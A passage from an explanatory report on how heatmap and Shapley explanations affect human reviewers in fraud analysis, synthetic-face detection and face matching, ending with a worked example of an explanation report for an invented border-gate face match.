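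| Kim and colleagues | Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations | neither |

### Shapley values and fraud analysts

The most direct evidence on how Shapley values affect professional decisions comes from tabular data, not images. In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reported an audit of eight Shapley variants in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and payment fraud. Participants saw each case with a model's risk score, usually alongside a bar chart of Shapley values and a few reasons in words. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

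No variant in the audit reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times as high with the best variant and 0.76 times as high with the worst. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for the best variant runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, which is consistent with anything from a small harm to a moderate benefit.

Confidence did rise, with the odds of a higher confidence rating 58% higher for the conditional variant and 49% higher for the one that replaces missing features with their averages. This is a problem for reviewers who must catch the model's mistakes, because they may feel surer of a wrong decision.

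The audit also tested whether standard benchmarks, including deletion and insertion, could predict how clear people found an explanation or how confident it made them. None of the scores was positively associated with either. People tended to be less confident with explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to use. The audit did not test whether the scores predicted correct decisions. People may use heatmaps differently from bar charts, since they can see what a region contains. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a high deletion score as evidence that an explanation will help a reviewer.

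### Reviewing faces

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment closer to forgery review in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*. More than 1,560 non-experts judged whether faces were authentic or generated by AI. Without help, they correctly identified 65.7% of the authentic faces and 51.9% of the generated ones. They then judged new faces with a detector's verdict, a class activation map (a forerunner of Grad-CAM), or both.

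Accuracy improved when people saw only the verdict, but not when they saw only the map. People who saw only the map were at a disadvantage because they didn't know which verdict it was meant to explain. The result may not hold for every kind of explanation, since *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI explanations did help people detect deepfakes. In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021), 84 people compared pairs of deepfake heatmaps and chose the one closer to their own idea of why the image was fake, so the study measured plausibility rather than whether the heatmaps helped people find errors.

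For face matching, the research mostly concerns advice without heatmaps. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that a simulated face recognition system improved people's accuracy, but they still did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) found that wrong advice lowered the accuracy of both face-matching professionals and novices. Showing a dissimilarity score next to the wrong advice did not help.

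Kokje, Lermer and colleagues report in *Factors influencing AI-supported decision-making in one-to-one face matching* that explainability did not help people catch the AI's errors but made them more certain of their decisions. A fuller account of the experiments, *Understanding the Influence of Design-Related Factors on Human-AI Teaming*, describes the added information as a similarity rating, so the explanation was probably not a heatmap.

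As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of face examiners, border officers or professional forgery reviewers working with LIME or SHAP heatmaps. The deepfake study *Fooling the Mind Twice* (November 2026) still lists explanatory feedback from detectors as a subject for future research. Anyone who introduces such heatmaps should therefore first run a trial in which some reviewers see only the system's decision and others also see the heatmap. The trial should include many cases that the system gets wrong, to show how many of those errors each group catches.

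### What to give a reviewer

A reviewer needs more than a coloured picture to check the explanation. The report below is for an invented face match at a border gate.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score and decision | similarity 0.47, threshold 0.40, so a match |
| Regions | 20 regions around facial landmarks, with outlines shown; glasses, hair and backdrop have their own regions |
| Fill | gate photograph altered, passport photograph intact; mid-grey fill, repeated with inpainting |
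| Runs | KernelSHAP, 5 seeds, 3,000 copies each |
| Main result | glasses ranked first in all 5 runs with both fills; median attribution 0.17 with grey, range 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Direct check | hiding only the glasses lowers the similarity to 0.31, below the threshold |
| Faithfulness test | better than 98 of 100 shuffled maps with grey and 96 of 100 with inpainting |

The direct check is needed because an attribution doesn't show what would happen if someone removed only that region. A report on a forgery verdict should explain the "fake" score even if the detector classified the image as real, and state whether converting the file to another format changes the score.

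It is less clear whether to show reviewers the system's overall accuracy. Boyd and colleagues found that this information increased people's trust and accuracy, while Kokje and colleagues found that AI advice helped most when it came without information about its accuracy. A trial could test both versions, and also whether reviewers catch more errors if they record their own verdict before seeing the system's decision or the heatmap.

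The report should also state the heatmap's limits in plain words next to it. For this match, the statement could read: "The map shows how the similarity score changed when we replaced parts of the gate photograph. It does not show whether the photographs are of the same person, or which detail of the glasses affected the score." The officer can then ask the traveller to take off the glasses before comparing the faces again.
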